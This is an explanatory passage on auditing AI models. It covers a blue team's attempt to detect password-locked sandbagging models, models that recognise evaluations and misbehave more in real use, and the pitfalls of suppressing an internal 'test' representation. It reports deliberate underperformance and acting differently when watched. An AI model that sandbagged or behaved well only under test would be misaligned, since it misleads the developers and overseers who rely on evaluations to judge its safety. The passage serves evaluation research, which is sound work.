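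In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes that looked for signs of deception in the models' activity. After 160 hours, it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbagging. The probes did better than the other methods, but they also produced false positives.

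In the second phase, the blue team could train the models on a few correct answers to the test questions. Training on a single correct answer was enough to raise both sandbagging models to their full performance. But training sometimes also improved the models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

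This result is more encouraging than the final count suggests for someone who wants to know what a model can do, because the training revealed the hidden ability even when the team couldn't tell whether the model had been concealing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in models with a password than in ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. They also couldn't estimate how often any of the methods would work, because they had so few models and only one blue team.

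### Models that recognise tests

The password represents a more general problem. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already tell when someone is evaluating them and behave differently as a result. If so, a developer can't assume that the failure rate in tests will hold in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it takes the situation for a test and in 5% of cases when it doesn't. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. The rates are then

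in tests: 0.9 · 0.001 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.0059

in use: 0.1 · 0.001 + 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.0451

The model misbehaves nearly eight times as often in use as in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.59% rate in tests.

Claims about what the model would output for a particular prompt are still true. If a real user sends exactly what the tester sent, and the rest of the system is the same, the distribution of outputs is the same too. The model can respond differently only if something in its input differs, such as an implausible story or a company that doesn't exist. The developer's mistake is to extend a claim about inputs that look like tests to inputs that don't. Tests built from real requests reduce this risk, but people may not notice every cue that a model can use.

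If researchers can find the activity inside a model that represents "this is a test", they can suppress it and run the tests again. If the measured rate of misbehaviour then rose from 0.6% to 5%, they might conclude that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests, and that the rate in real use is close to 5%.

Experiments on other internal features give reasons to doubt this inference. In AuditBench, researchers steered models towards honesty, which should have made the hidden behaviour easier to find. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Suppressing the idea of a test could likewise produce misbehaviour by disturbing the model. Lee and colleagues point out that many proposed features affect several behaviours, and that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. A direction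 labelled "test" might also represent fiction or suspicion of the user.

Finding that suppression changes nothing is also inconclusive, because the model may detect tests in more than one way, and removing one representation would leave the others working. In Li and colleagues' networks, disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so an intervention's effect on test prompts may not reliably predict its effect on other inputs.

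Even a clean result comes from an edited model on a test prompt, but the developer wants to know how the unedited model behaves on a real one. Two checks would make it safer to infer one from the other. The first is to suppress a random direction by the same amount, which should have little effect on misbehaviour. The second is to suppress the "test" direction on real requests that the model doesn't mistake for tests. This should also have little effect, because there would be hardly anything to suppress. If misbehaviour rose on these requests too, the intervention would be causing at least some of it.
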